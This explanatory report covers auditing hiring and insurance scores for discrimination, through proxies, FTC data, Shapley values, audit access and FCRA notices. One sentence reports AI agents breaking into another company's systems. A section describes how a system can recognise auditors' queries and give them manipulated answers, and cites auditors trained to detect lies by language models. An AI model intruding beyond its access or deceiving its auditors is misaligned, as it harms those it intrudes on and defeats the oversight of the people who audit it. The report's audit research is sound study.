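When many employers use the same score, the same person may be rejected by all of them, and an employer's own test cannot detect this. Among pymetrics applicants who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. The average rejection rate was 41.8%, so if the decisions had been independent, about 3% (0.418⁴) would have been rejected for all four. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none. Using the actual rejection rate at each position instead of the average, the researchers confirmed that such repeated rejections were more common than independent decisions would produce.

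Two features of the system help explain this. Applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, so a bad session also counted against them at the next employer, and 42 of the models scored applicants for more than one company. The researchers also re-analysed an earlier experiment that had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the number of applicants rejected by every company was about what would be expected if the companies had decided independently.

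Pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models to find out whether some people were unsuited to all of the jobs. All 939 people with usable results got a recommendation from at least 52 models. But people don't apply for every job. When the researchers limited the simulation to positions with overlapping applicants, a person needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

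The study is limited as evidence about purchased scores because its data came from one vendor's games rather than from data brokers. Only about 40% of applicants gave their race, and many lived outside the United States, although the researchers applied US tests. The researchers did not know whom the employers finally hired or how well anyone performed, so they could not tell whether the models chose good employees or whether the people rejected everywhere would have done well. Broker data might produce repeated rejections even more often, because a conviction wrongly listed in a broker's file could reach every employer that uses the file, but nobody has measured this on a comparable scale.

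### Why deleting race or sex is not enough

A proxy is a permitted piece of data that stands in for a protected trait. Suppose Tarnbrook's vendor trains a model on managers' ratings, and managers have rated members of group X 4.0 on average and members of group Y 3.5, wherever they live. The vendor deletes group membership from the data but keeps the district where each person lives. In the north of the city 90% of employees belong to group X, and in the south 80% belong to group Y. The average rating is then 3.95 in the north and 3.60 in the south, so the model learns to deduct 0.35 points from everyone who lives in the south, including members of group X.

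Deleting the district may not help much either. Commute length, school attended and previous employers each give some indication of where a person lives, and a model can combine them. According to Black and colleagues, lenders commonly sort inputs into a red list of those a model may not use, a yellow list of those that need more analysis, and a green list. This catches obvious proxies, but ten inputs that each look harmless may together predict race quite well.

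An input can be both a proxy for race and a useful predictor. For example, a long commute might make people of any race more likely to quit. Removing commute length from the score would reduce the gap between groups but might make the score less accurate.

If a licensee can change the inputs, it can test for proxies one decision at a time. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes a method that scores a candidate, replaces the protected traits and their suspected proxies with values typical of the advantaged group, and scores the candidate again. If the score of Tarnbrook's applicant rises from 2.5 to 3, the original values kept her from getting an interview. The test needs only two queries per person.

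Barach, an independent researcher, tested the method on US census records, treating an income over $50,000 as selection. Reviewing the 5% of decisions that the method ranked highest found 55% of the people whom the protected inputs had harmed, compared with 6% when reviewers chose cases by group membership. But Barach defined "harmed" by making the same change to the inputs that the method makes, so this result shows that the method ranks cases well, not that it finds all discrimination. The method misses any proxy the tester has not listed. Reversing the flagged decisions also failed to bring the groups to the legal standard, because accepted qualifications were correlated with the protected traits.

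Tarnbrook could use this method on the parts of an application that it sends to the vendor, but not on data that the vendor adds. Corrie can hardly use it, because it sends only identifying details, and changing those might return someone else's score.

### Does a credit-based score stand in for race?

The FTC's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), a study of car insurance that Congress ordered, is the largest public attempt to separate prediction from proxy effects. The FTC took customers' race from Social Security records where it could, which avoids many of the errors of estimating race from addresses.

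The scores differed greatly between racial and ethnic groups. Among African Americans, 26% were in the lowest-scoring tenth of customers and 3% in the highest. The median African American customer scored at the 23rd percentile and the median Hispanic customer at the 32nd. Adjusting for age, sex and average neighbourhood income raised these only to the 27th and 37th. When the FTC added the scores to a model of claims, the average predicted cost of claims rose by 10% for African Americans and 4.2% for Hispanics, and fell by 1.6% for white customers.

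This kind of gap has two possible explanations. The invented figures below illustrate one of them, using a score that is connected to claims only through group membership.

| Average claims cost | High scores | Low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Group X | $500 | $500 |
| Group Y | $700 | $700 |
| Everyone | $540 | $660 |

Within each group, the score predicts no difference in cost. The $120 difference in the bottom row arises because group X makes up 80% of the people with high scores and 20% of those with low scores. If the score were a genuine predictor, low scorers would also cost more than high scorers within each group.

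The FTC first examined each racial and ethnic group separately. It found that people with lower scores had higher claims costs among white, Black, Hispanic and Asian customers alike, so the score did not work only as a proxy for race.

It could still have worked partly as one, but only if the groups' costs differed for reasons the rest of the model missed, and for most kinds of cover they did. With other risk factors held equal, insurers paid out 48% more on African Americans than on white customers for injuries to others and 43% more for collisions. Payouts for damage to other people's property did not differ significantly between the two groups.

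Finally, the FTC added race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income to the model and measured how much the effect of the score shrank. For collision cover, people with the lowest scores cost 2.03 times as much as those with the highest before the addition, and 1.93 times as much after it. The score had raised African Americans' predicted costs by 10% and Hispanics' by 4.2%, and these increases fell to 8.9% and 3.5%. On this measure, about a ninth of the score's effect on African Americans came from its acting as a proxy for race, ethnicity and income. Other common rating factors, such as location and how long someone had been a customer, had proportionally similar proxy effects.

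The results for Asian customers show why the whole model needs testing, not just the scores. Asian customers had scores similar to white customers', but adding scores to the model lowered Asian customers' predicted costs by 4.9%. Without scores, the model had put more weight on being a new customer and on buying little cover, both of which were common among Asian customers. Corrie's method of pricing each policy with an average score would miss this kind of change because it leaves the weights on the other factors unchanged.

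Consumer and civil rights groups criticised the study when it came out. In a statement published by the Consumer Federation of America (2007), Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center said that the FTC had played down its findings on race and emphasised the scores' ability to predict claims. This criticism of the study's emphasis is fair, because African American customers would have paid the full 10% increase whatever its cause, even though the proxy effect was small. The critics also suggested that other factors might explain the link between credit and claims, but the FTC had already said that it did not know why the link existed.

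No later public study has repeated the FTC's test on the same scale, but there is newer evidence on prices. *Evaluating Unintentional Bias in Private Passenger Automobile Insurance*, a study by the DC Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking, compared premiums in Washington, DC, by drivers' inferred race. Black drivers paid an average of $1,031 a year, 1.46 times the $705 that white drivers paid, according to Carrier Management (2024), an insurance news site. Hispanic drivers paid $849. The department identified several actual or potential reasons for the gap. NAMIC, an association of mutual insurers, called the method flawed and said the results did not support a finding of unfair discrimination. Premiums depend on much more than credit, so these gaps don't show whether the proxy effect has grown or shrunk since 2007.

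### When the groups' risks differ

An impact ratio does not adjust for differences in risk. Suppose group Y's drivers live mostly in the city, where traffic is heavier, and 11% of them make a claim each year, compared with 8% of group X. If a score predicts claims well, group Y's scores will be worse on average, even if two drivers with the same habits and routes always get the same score.

Corrie can check whether a score means the same thing in each group by comparing the claims of people with similar scores. In this example it does, but the groups still fare differently.

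| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Share rated high-risk | 20% | 40% |
| High-risk drivers who claim | 20% | 20% |
| Low-risk drivers who claim | 5% | 5% |
| All drivers who claim | 8% | 11% |
| Claim-free drivers rated high-risk | 17% | 36% |

An insurer could cite the second and third rows as evidence that the score is fair, since a high-risk rating means a 20% chance of a claim in either group. A claim-free driver from group Y could object that, as the last row shows, she was twice as likely as a claim-free driver from group X to be charged more. Both are right about the figures. Statisticians have proved that when the groups' claim rates differ, no imperfect score can mean the same thing in both groups and also make both kinds of mistake equally often in each. Corrie has to decide which kind of equality it wants, or find out which the law requires.

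The check is also unreliable when it uses a poor measure of the outcome. The health-care score described earlier would have passed a check against costs, even though costs were a poor measure of illness. Similarly, managers can underrate one group's work, and records of traffic violations depend partly on where the police stop cars.

Some lenders avoid the question by comparing a model's predictions with each group's past default rate. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that the lender considered a model low-risk if it did not widen the historic gap between groups. Passing this test is reasonable evidence that the model does not exaggerate the gap. But the test treats the whole historic gap as justified, and does not show whether another model could predict just as well with a smaller gap.

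Insurers and their critics would disagree about who should pay for risk even if a score measured it perfectly. Insurers object, as they do with other rating factors, to charging safer drivers more to cover riskier ones. Critics answer that a group's higher risk may result from earlier discrimination, for example in where its members could buy homes, and that higher premiums harm them again. A statistical test can measure how much money is at stake, but it can't determine who should pay.

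### Looking for a less discriminatory alternative

When a test finds a gap, the next step is to look for another way of making the decision that serves the same purpose with a smaller gap. This is also the last step of a disparate-impact case in employment law. After the applicant shows unequal results and the employer shows that the practice serves a real business need, the applicant can still win by proving that the employer could have used a less discriminatory alternative.

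Tarnbrook can try some alternatives without the vendor's help. In job A, 80% of group X and 60% of group Y scored 3 or more. If 90% and 76% scored at least 2.5, lowering the cut-off to 2.5 for everyone would raise the impact ratio from 0.75 to 0.84 but require 114 more interviews. Tarnbrook could also use the score only to decide the order in which recruiters read applications, or compare it with a rival vendor's score. If the groups are racial, it cannot lower the cut-off for group Y alone, because federal law has prohibited that since 1991.

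Changing the model itself requires the vendor's cooperation. Most of the lenders' staff who spoke to Black and colleagues said they removed one input at a time and retrained the model. Corrie's vendor might find that dropping night trips reduces the lift from 1.30 to 1.28 but cuts the gap between groups by a third. Dropping them would also help the hospital porter on the night shift. A few lenders built thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest of those that performed within 1–2% of the best.

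The hard part is agreeing how much accuracy to give up to reduce discrimination. One participant described modellers who insisted that a change of 0.000001 in a standard accuracy measure was meaningful. Another pointed out that the same firms let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, and asked why they could not accept such a loss for this purpose. This objection is strong because avoiding a loss too small to justify retraining can hardly be essential to the business. A participant who had seen no regular bias testing in insurance said that insurers would not do it unless the law required them to.

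A failed search for a less discriminatory score is weak evidence that none exists. In 2007 the FTC built its own credit-based score from 15 of 180 variables and then tried to narrow the racial gap. It added controls for race when building the score, built another version using only white customers, and gave less weight to the variables that differed most between groups. None of these methods narrowed the gap while predicting as well as the original score. The FTC concluded that no such model was readily available, but it did not rule one out, and a vendor today can try far more models than the FTC did.

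Recent research has tried to make the search take less work and its result easier to judge. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) recommends comparing different types of model before adjusting any one of them. A vendor might compare a regression with a set of decision trees, since two types can be about equally accurate but have different gaps. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) offers a rule for when to stop. As the vendor trains more models, it calculates an upper limit on the likely gain from further searching, and it can stop when that limit is small. An outsider can also use the point at which a vendor stopped to estimate how little it valued a smaller gap. Corrie could reasonably ask for a record of the search even if the vendor refused to show it any of the models.

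Applicants who sue are in a worse position, because they have to prove that an alternative exists and usually have neither the model nor the money to train a comparable one. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes training as few as seven small models to estimate the best combinations of accuracy and fairness that a large model could achieve. If the vendor's model does much worse than these estimates, a better one should be possible. The applicants would still need test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and the amount of data used to train it, so a court might have to order the vendor to supply them. The paper tests the method only on artificial data, not on a real hiring score.

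Any such test also depends on what counts as an alternative. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops a statistical test for whether an alternative exists, and requires it to be at least as accurate for both groups, at least as fair, and strictly better in some respect. Under this strict definition, a model that halved the gap but was 0.1% less accurate would not qualify. According to *Statistical Guarantees*, however, courts have sometimes accepted alternatives with real drawbacks.

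A vendor that tries 1,000 models on the same 900 applicants will also find some that look fair by chance. Before switching, Tarnbrook should run the new score on applicants whose data the vendor didn't use in its search and recompute the impact ratio for each job.

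## Finding out what the model learned from the data

Tests for discrimination measure a score's effect on different groups, but they do not show what causes that effect. If Corrie Mutual finds that its driving score raises one group's premiums, the cause could be hard braking, night trips or data the vendor bought from a broker. How much Corrie can learn about the cause depends on what the vendor lets it see.

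### Five levels of access

| What Corrie can see | What it can find out | What it still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | Whether scores predict claims and differ between groups | Which inputs matter |
| Scores with the inputs behind them | How scores rise and fall with each input | Which of two inputs the model uses, if they always move together |
| Documentation | What outcome the vendor trained the model to predict, and how the vendor tested it | Whether the documents describe the live system |
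| Model internals | How the model computes any score, including one for an invented driver | Why training produced those weights |
| Training data | Whose records and which errors shaped the weights | Whether the same patterns will hold next year |

A vendor can grant one level of access and withhold the one above it in the table. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls query access "black-box" and full access to the internals "white-box". It puts documentation and training data in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, because someone could read all of a model's weights without learning how the vendor chose its data. For example, a hospital could have learned from the vendor's documentation that the model behind the health-care score described earlier predicted costs. The hospital would have had great difficulty working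 this out from the scores.

More access helps little if the sample is too small. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two models, one of which predicted reoffending among 25,835 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia. That model's predictions differed by seven percentage points between Black and white people. Yet more than 10% of audits with 1,000 people, and 25% of those with 500, found a gap in the wrong direction. Leaving out weak inputs when querying the model made little difference, but auditors could go wrong if they left out an important one. Corrie would face this problem if the vendor's list of inputs omitted a purchased credit score.

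### When the licensee can submit only an identity

Researchers usually study a model through queries by changing one input and checking whether the score changes. Corrie cannot do this because it submits only identifying details. Creating fake users, as researchers often do to study websites, would not work either, because a fake driver has no file at a data broker.

The most direct solution is a test environment, a copy of the scoring system that accepts invented files. Corrie could submit a file for a driver with two night trips a week, then an identical file with three. Testing would require a complete list of inputs and evidence that the copy works like the live system. The invented files should avoid impossible combinations, such as five night trips and no mileage.

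Alternatively, an independent auditor could work inside the vendor, changing inputs in real files and reporting the results without handing over the files. How much the auditor could learn would depend on the terms of the visit. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an investigation at OpenAI after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Under similar terms, an auditor working for Corrie might be unable to test how changing a night trip affects the score.

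Without the vendor's help, Corrie can turn to its customers. It already has their scores, and customers who volunteer can ask the vendor for the records in their files, which would give Corrie both the scores and their inputs. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) used data-access requests in this way to study Uber's pay system. Through a non-profit organisation, 258 British drivers obtained their data on more than 1.5 million trips. Each driver typically received 40 to 45 files, which the researchers had to interpret and join together. The files showed that Uber kept as much as half the fare on some trips, which drivers could not see in the app. An earlier campaign, OpenSCHUFA, used such requests to study Germany's best-known credit score.

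Corrie could then look for pairs of customers whose files differ in only one input. Such pairs are rare among volunteers. If a model has ten inputs and each falls into one of four equally common bands, two random people have a 1 in 262,144 chance of matching on any particular nine. Five hundred volunteers make 124,750 pairs, so Corrie would probably find none that differ only in a given input. A corrected record can give a better comparison. If a customer gets a wrongly recorded trip deleted and her score rises from 62 to 66 the next day, the trip had probably lowered her score by four points, provided nothing else in her file changed.

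Volunteers may also differ from other customers, because people who suspect an error are more likely to ask for their files. The files may leave out values that the vendor calculates only when it computes the score.

### Surrogate models and Shapley values

With scores and inputs for 500 customers, Corrie can build a surrogate model, which *Machine and Deep Learning for Credit Scoring* (2024) defines as any interpretable approximation of the original. Corrie should fit it to 400 of the customers and test it on the other 100. The resulting formula might start at 90 and subtract three points for each hard brake per 100 miles and two for each weekly night trip. If the formula is usually within two points of the vendor's scores in the test but off by 15 for people who drive little, the vendor's model is treating low mileage in a way that the formula leaves out.

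A surrogate can match the scores well and still be wrong about what causes them. If the vendor's model uses total mileage, which Corrie's formula omits, and people who drive more also drive more at night, the formula will attribute the effect of mileage to night trips.

Shapley values measure something narrower, which is how much each input contributed to one person's score. They come from a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation among the members of a group. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) uses the method to divide the difference between two people's scores among the inputs. Calculating Shapley values requires running the model on altered files, which usually only the vendor or an auditor can do.

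Suppose a typical driver scores 80 and Maria Lopez scores 62. The vendor runs the model on the two mixed cases as well.

| | Typical number of night trips | Maria's night trips |
|---|---|---|
| Typical braking | 80 | 76 |
| Maria's braking | 74 | 62 |

Maria's braking alone lowers the score by 6 points and her night trips alone lower it by 4, but together they lower it by 18, because this model takes off extra points for hard braking by people who drive at night. The points attributed to each therefore depend on which one the vendor changes first. If the vendor changes braking first, braking accounts for 6 points and night trips for 12. If it changes night trips first, they account for 4 and braking for 14. The Shapley value is the average over both orders, so braking gets −10 and night trips get −8, which add up to the full −18.

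For a model with *m* inputs, the value of input *i* is

φᵢ = (1/*m*!) Σ [*f*(earlier inputs and *i*) − *f*(earlier inputs)]

where the sum runs over every order in which the inputs can change, and *f* is the score after the listed inputs have changed to the person's own values.

The explanation of Maria's score depends on whom the vendor compares her with. If it compares her with a typical driver who makes as many night trips, the starting score is 76, and braking accounts for all 14 points of the difference between that and her score. Night trips account for none. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, found the same effect in a model of death rates. When they compared a 74-year-old man with the general population, his age and sex seemed very important. When they compared him with other older men, sex no longer mattered and exercise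 mattered much more. A vendor can therefore remove night driving from an explanation without changing the model, so Corrie should ask which drivers the vendor used for the comparison.

With 20 inputs, calculating exact Shapley values takes more than 500,000 combinations for each input, so general-purpose software usually estimates them from a sample. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeated such estimates with SHAP, the most widely used method, keeping the person, the model and the prediction the same. In one example, where a model rejected a loan applicant with high confidence, the top three factors in the first run were the loan amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In another run, they were savings, the state of the applicant's current account and credit history. Each run used only 100 comparison people, a number common in SHAP's tutorials.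 Larger samples can give steadier results, and faster exact methods exist for some types of model, including decision trees. A vendor that reports Shapley values should run the calculation several times and say whether the leading factors changed.

### When two inputs always move together

Even an exact calculation may not reveal what the model learned. Suppose Corrie's vendor buys two variables from a broker, the number of night trips per week and a "shift work" index from 0 to 5. The broker calculates the index from the night trips, so the two numbers are always equal. The vendor could end up with any of the three models below, and each would give a driver with three night trips a week a score of 68.

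| Model | Points due to night trips | Points due to shift work | Score if night trips are 3 and the index is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 − 4 × night trips | −12 | 0 | 68 |
| 80 − 4 × shift work | 0 | −12 | 80 |
| 80 − 4 × the average of the two | −6 | −6 | 74 |

The models give every real driver identical scores, so they predict claims equally well and produce the same gap between groups. But one explanation attributes a driver's score to her habits, another to her job, and the last to both. Corrie could use the final column to tell the models apart, but only in a test environment, because no real driver has three night trips and an index of 0. The test would show only which variable this model uses. The training data can't show which variable causes accidents, because the two never differ in it.

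The choice between the models starts to matter when the broker changes how it calculates the index. If the broker starts using job titles, the models will give the same people different scores, even though the vendor has changed nothing.

Real inputs are rarely identical, but many are closely correlated. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of such inputs can always reflect the model, stay the same when the vendor retrains it, and also rank every input. When two correlated inputs are equally important, retraining with different random choices reverses their order up to half the time. In boosted decision trees, each tree corrects the errors of those before it, so whichever input the first tree happens to use is credited with the information the two share, leaving less credit for the other. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*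 (2026) describes this effect. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

They conclude that an audit that uses one model's rankings to look for proxies can be no better than chance. This applies to the models a vendor's method tends to produce, but less so to a particular model. If Corrie's model uses the shift-work index, an exact explanation will correctly report that, because the random choice happened earlier, in training. The next version might use night trips instead, so Corrie could find a proxy one year and not the next with no real change in its prices. The problem also fades when one input clearly matters more. In the study's simulations, inputs with a correlation of 0.7 stopped switching ranks once their true effects differed moderately.

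Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the explanations of at least 25 retrained models, which brings reversals below 1% and shows inputs as tied when the data cannot separate them. Only the vendor, or someone with its training data, can do this. For discrimination, Corrie suggests a simpler option, relying on the difference in premiums between groups, which is the same whichever variable it is attributed to.

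### When an input is another vendor's score

Some purchased scores use other purchased scores as inputs. Suppose Maria's score of 62 came instead from a model that combines her braking with a credit-based score from a second company. The driving-score vendor can calculate that braking lowered her score by 8 points and the credit-based score lowered it by 10, but it cannot say what lowered the credit-based score.

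Chen and colleagues developed a way for companies to explain such a chain without sharing their models. The driving-score vendor tells the credit company that the credit-based score accounts for −10. Maria's credit-based score is 50 points below the comparison person's, 30 because of late payments and 20 because of a short credit history. The credit company splits the −10 in the same proportions, into −6 for late payments and −4 for the short history, and sends these figures back to the vendor. With −8 for braking, the total is still −18.

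The researchers tried this on a simulated bank that used a fraud score and a credit score. The bank's own explanation listed the two scores as important. The combined explanation traced them to facts such as the age of the applicant's oldest account and how recently she had missed a payment.

Every company has to take part and use the same comparison people, and a company gains little by explaining its score to another company's customers. Opposite effects can also cancel out. If late payments lowered Maria's credit-based score by 20 points and a long credit history raised it by 20, her score would equal the comparison person's, and the method would assign zero to both factors. Averaging over many comparison people reduces this problem. Chen and colleagues suggest that exact methods or interpretable models may suit high-stakes decisions better, though they acknowledge that neither is feasible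 for many chains of secret models.

### How a vendor can pass an audit with false answers

All these methods assume that the answers come from the system that scores real people. Suppose the test environment runs a model that ignores night trips, while the live system takes points off for them. Corrie adds night trips to an invented file, sees no change in the score and wrongly concludes that it does not penalise shift workers. This can happen without dishonesty if the vendor updates the live model and forgets to update the test copy.

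A dishonest vendor could also set up the live system to recognise an auditor's account, or files with suspiciously round numbers, and respond using a fairer model. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Casper and colleagues point out that someone who can only query a system cannot examine the model separately from a filter that changes its answers.

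Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argued that auditors should have at least query access. They also wrote that the results of querying a system are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how it behaves in practice. This holds only if the vendor handles the auditor's queries exactly as it handles a customer's.

Corrie can use its old scores to check whether the audited model gives the same results as the live system. It can choose 100 past scores at random and ask an auditor inside the vendor to recompute them with the audited model and the inputs stored at the time. If the live system had given a different score in 5% of cases, there would be only a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) that all 100 matched. The check requires the old inputs, so Corrie should ask in advance whether the vendor keeps them.

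### How much access an audit needs

Goyal, Cen and Ho measured how much an auditor gains from seeing inside a model, compared with making more queries or using more computing power. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied all three resources together. In the first two experiments, the audited models were also small networks, which gave yes-or-no answers about artificial data with five inputs.

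| | Estimating a fairness gap | Detecting manipulated answers |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor's task | Estimate the difference between two groups' average predictions | Decide whether the developer returned the model's answer to a different case |
| Models audited | 1,650 | 1,500 |
| Queries | 4 to 100 per estimate | 1 to 1,400 per model |
| Gain from more queries | Average error fell by 0.04–0.10 with a moderately large or larger auditor | Detection improved up to about 100 queries if the auditor could see more than yes or no |
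| Gain from more computing power | Average error fell by 0.02–0.10 | Little, beyond the smallest auditors |
| Gain from seeing inside | Average error fell by 0.01–0.03 | Detection rose from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average |

The fairness gap runs from 0 to 1, so an error of 0.10 is ten percentage points. The detection figure is the chance that the auditor finds a randomly chosen manipulated answer more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing. An auditor that saw only yes-or-no answers stayed at about 0.50 no matter how many queries it made.

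These results make sense given the two tasks. A fairness gap is a difference between outputs, so an auditor with enough outputs can estimate it without looking inside the model. The manipulated answers were chosen to look plausible, so a "yes" alone doesn't show which case produced it. Seeing the raw score behind the answer raised detection by 0.08, and access to the internal layers added most of the remaining improvement. Corrie receives a number instead of a yes or no, so it is closest to an auditor with the raw score, whose detection rate was still not much better than guessing.

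The exact figures probably do not carry over to a commercial driving score, which may have hundreds of inputs. The artificial auditors also learned from over 1,000 other models whose gaps or manipulations the researchers already knew, and nobody has such a collection of driving scores. They looked for only one kind of manipulation, and an auditor trained to find one kind could miss others. In a third experiment, auditors learned to detect lies by large language models. With full access and the most data, they scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but averaged 0.67 on new kinds.

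### Trade secrets

Vendors object that access would let customers and competitors copy their product. The objection applies even to queries, because a surrogate model trained on the answers could be accurate enough to serve as a working copy. The objection is much weaker for the list of inputs, the names of suppliers and the results of past tests, which Corrie could use to judge the score but not to rebuild it.

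Google offered another argument in 2021, when it told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing its outputs. Goyal and colleagues' fairness experiment partly supports this, but their manipulation experiment does not, because a dishonest vendor would change the outputs.

In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, first published in 2019, Katyal (2026) argues that secrecy stops civil rights law from reaching discrimination by private companies. One remedy she proposes is protecting whistleblowers. An employee may know that a vendor trained its model on data it had promised to delete, which no outside test would reveal. But a licensee cannot rely on an employee coming forward.

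Checking a single score can take a lot of information. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The assessment company told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally, and claimed the rest was a trade secret. An expert appointed by a Vienna court concluded that she needed her own data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. To verify this information, she would also need a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. According to the law firm Arthur Cox (2025), the Court of Justice held that a company claiming a trade secret must disclose it to a court or data-protection authority for assessment.

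Three arrangements can protect a secret while letting someone examine it.

- **Confidential review.** An auditor signs a confidentiality agreement and studies the model on the vendor's premises or through a secure connection. Casper and colleagues describe a version in which the auditor can run any analysis but cannot copy the model. Corrie receives the conclusions and has to trust the auditor, so it should help choose the auditor and agree the questions, ideally before it signs the licence.
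- **Escrow.** The vendor deposits the model with an independent custodian, who releases it if there is a lawsuit or the vendor goes bankrupt, as Wejo did. The deposit needs to include every version, along with the inputs used for past scores. Otherwise, nobody can reconstruct why Maria got 62 two years ago.
- **Disclosure to regulators only.** This exposes the secret to the fewest people, and a regulator can compare many vendors. But Corrie may learn only that the regulator did not object, which is little help in deciding whether the score suits its own customers.

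Vendors also refuse access to protect the privacy of people in the data. For fairness tests, they can often supply group totals instead of individual files. In Zaccour and colleagues' simulations, totals covering more than 5,000 people stayed reliable after random noise was added for privacy, unless the amount of noise was unusually large.

### Models simple enough to read

A licensee can avoid much of this work by buying a score that needs no separate explanation. SCHUFA, the company behind Germany's best-known credit score, has introduced one. According to PwC Legal, it uses 12 criteria instead of the roughly 250 pieces of data in the old method, and having no payment problems earns a person 264 points. Total scores range from 100 to 999, and SCHUFA shows the same score to the person and to companies. SCHUFA says people can calculate it themselves without knowledge of statistics.

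A simple model can predict as well as a complex one, contrary to the usual objection. The computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested this in 2018 on COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts used to predict reoffending. Its formula was secret and could draw on 137 facts about a defendant. Among about 7,000 defendants in a Florida county, COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, while a formula using only age and the number of previous convictions was right about 67% of the time.

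That result may not hold for driving scores, where the data are richer. Zaccour and colleagues compared several types of model, and boosted trees did best on both datasets, ahead of a regression. A short formula cannot replace image recognition for judging a roof from an aerial photograph. But when the inputs are already numbers, a formula can be nearly as accurate as a more complex model. For example, the extra points for hard braking by night drivers could be one more line in a readable formula.

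To measure the loss, Corrie can ask the vendor to fit a readable model to the same past drivers and compare both models on policies not used to fit either one. If the lift falls from 1.30 to 1.28, Corrie would lose little and gain a score that its own staff can check. If it falls to 1.10, most of the score's value would be lost.

People do not necessarily accept a score because they can see how it was calculated. vzbv (2026), the federation of German consumer organisations, collected complaints from people whose SCHUFA rating had dropped under the new system although their finances had not changed. One person, whose rating had fallen to "good", called the change neither transparent nor justified. A published formula lets people check the arithmetic, but it does not explain why the company chose those criteria or prove that the records are right. If one of the inputs is another vendor's score,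 the formula also does not show how that score was calculated.

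## Telling people that a score was used and why

People may not know that a score about them exists, and those who find out usually do so from a notice. In the United States, the FCRA determines when most employers and insurers that buy consumer reports must send a notice, but it mainly requires them to tell people where the information came from. Some newer state laws, and European law, also require an explanation of the decision.

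### Notices to job applicants

If Tarnbrook Stores' match score is a consumer report, the document telling the applicant about the report may contain nothing else except her authorisation. Courts apply this rule strictly. In *Syed v. M-I* (2017), the federal appeals court for California and other western states held that an employer had wilfully violated the FCRA by putting a release from liability on the same form. Federal law doesn't require Tarnbrook's form to describe the score, so an applicant can authorise "a consumer report" without learning that it will include a prediction of how long she will stay in the job.

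Suppose she scores 2.5, below Tarnbrook's cut-off of 3. Tarnbrook then has to send her a copy of the report before rejecting her. The Act does not say how long Tarnbrook has to wait after sending it, but FTC staff wrote in 1997 that five business days seemed reasonable. If the vendor sent Tarnbrook her work history along with the score, she may notice that her last job is missing. If it sent only the score, Tarnbrook has nothing else to copy, and she has to request her file from the vendor to find the mistake.

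After the rejection, Tarnbrook must give her the vendor's name, address and phone number. It must tell her that she can get a free copy of her file if she asks within 60 days, and that she can dispute errors. It must also tell her that the vendor did not make the decision and cannot give her the specific reasons for it. The FCRA does not require Tarnbrook to give the reasons for its decision.

Credit scores are a partial exception. Since 2011, a company that relies on one has had to disclose the number, its possible range and the main factors that lowered it. But the Act defines a credit score as a score lenders use to predict credit behaviour, such as default, so this duty does not cover a match score or a driving score.

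### When an insurer owes a notice

The only notice Corrie Mutual owes customers is the one after an adverse action, such as refusing or cancelling cover or increasing a charge. An increase is easy to identify for an existing customer, but a new customer has no earlier premium for comparison. The insurer Safeco sent no notices to new customers, on the theory that a first quote could not be an increase.

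The Supreme Court rejected that theory in *Safeco v. Burr*, the same decision that defined recklessness under the Act. It held that an insurer must compare the price it charges a new customer with the price it would have charged if it had ignored the report.

| New customer | Price charged | Price ignoring the report | Does Corrie owe a notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below-average score | $1,150 | $1,100 | Yes |
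| Average score | $1,100 | $1,100 | No |
| Best score | $900 | $1,100 | No |

The customer with the average score gets no notice even though a better score would have saved her $200. The Court thought Congress more likely cared whether a report left someone worse off than if the company had never looked at it. It also worried that people would ignore notices if almost everyone received them. If only 5% of Corrie's 100,000 customers got the best price, comparing everyone with the best score would require 95,000 notices.

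This is a sensible way to limit the number of notices, but it leaves some errors hidden. If a customer's file includes another driver's hard braking, and this lowers her score from the best to the average, she pays $200 more a year and gets no notice that might lead her to check. She can still ask the vendor for her file, but only if she knows the vendor exists.

Corrie has to work out for itself the $1,100 it would charge if it ignored the report, and its method affects who gets a notice. Suppose it charges $1,160 when the vendor cannot find a file, because drivers without files tend to make more claims. It should not use that price as the baseline, since $1,150 would then look like a discount. The comparison is also unclear if a driving score adds $50 while a claims history from another company takes off $60. The Court did not have to decide such a case, so Corrie would be safer sending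 a notice about the driving score.

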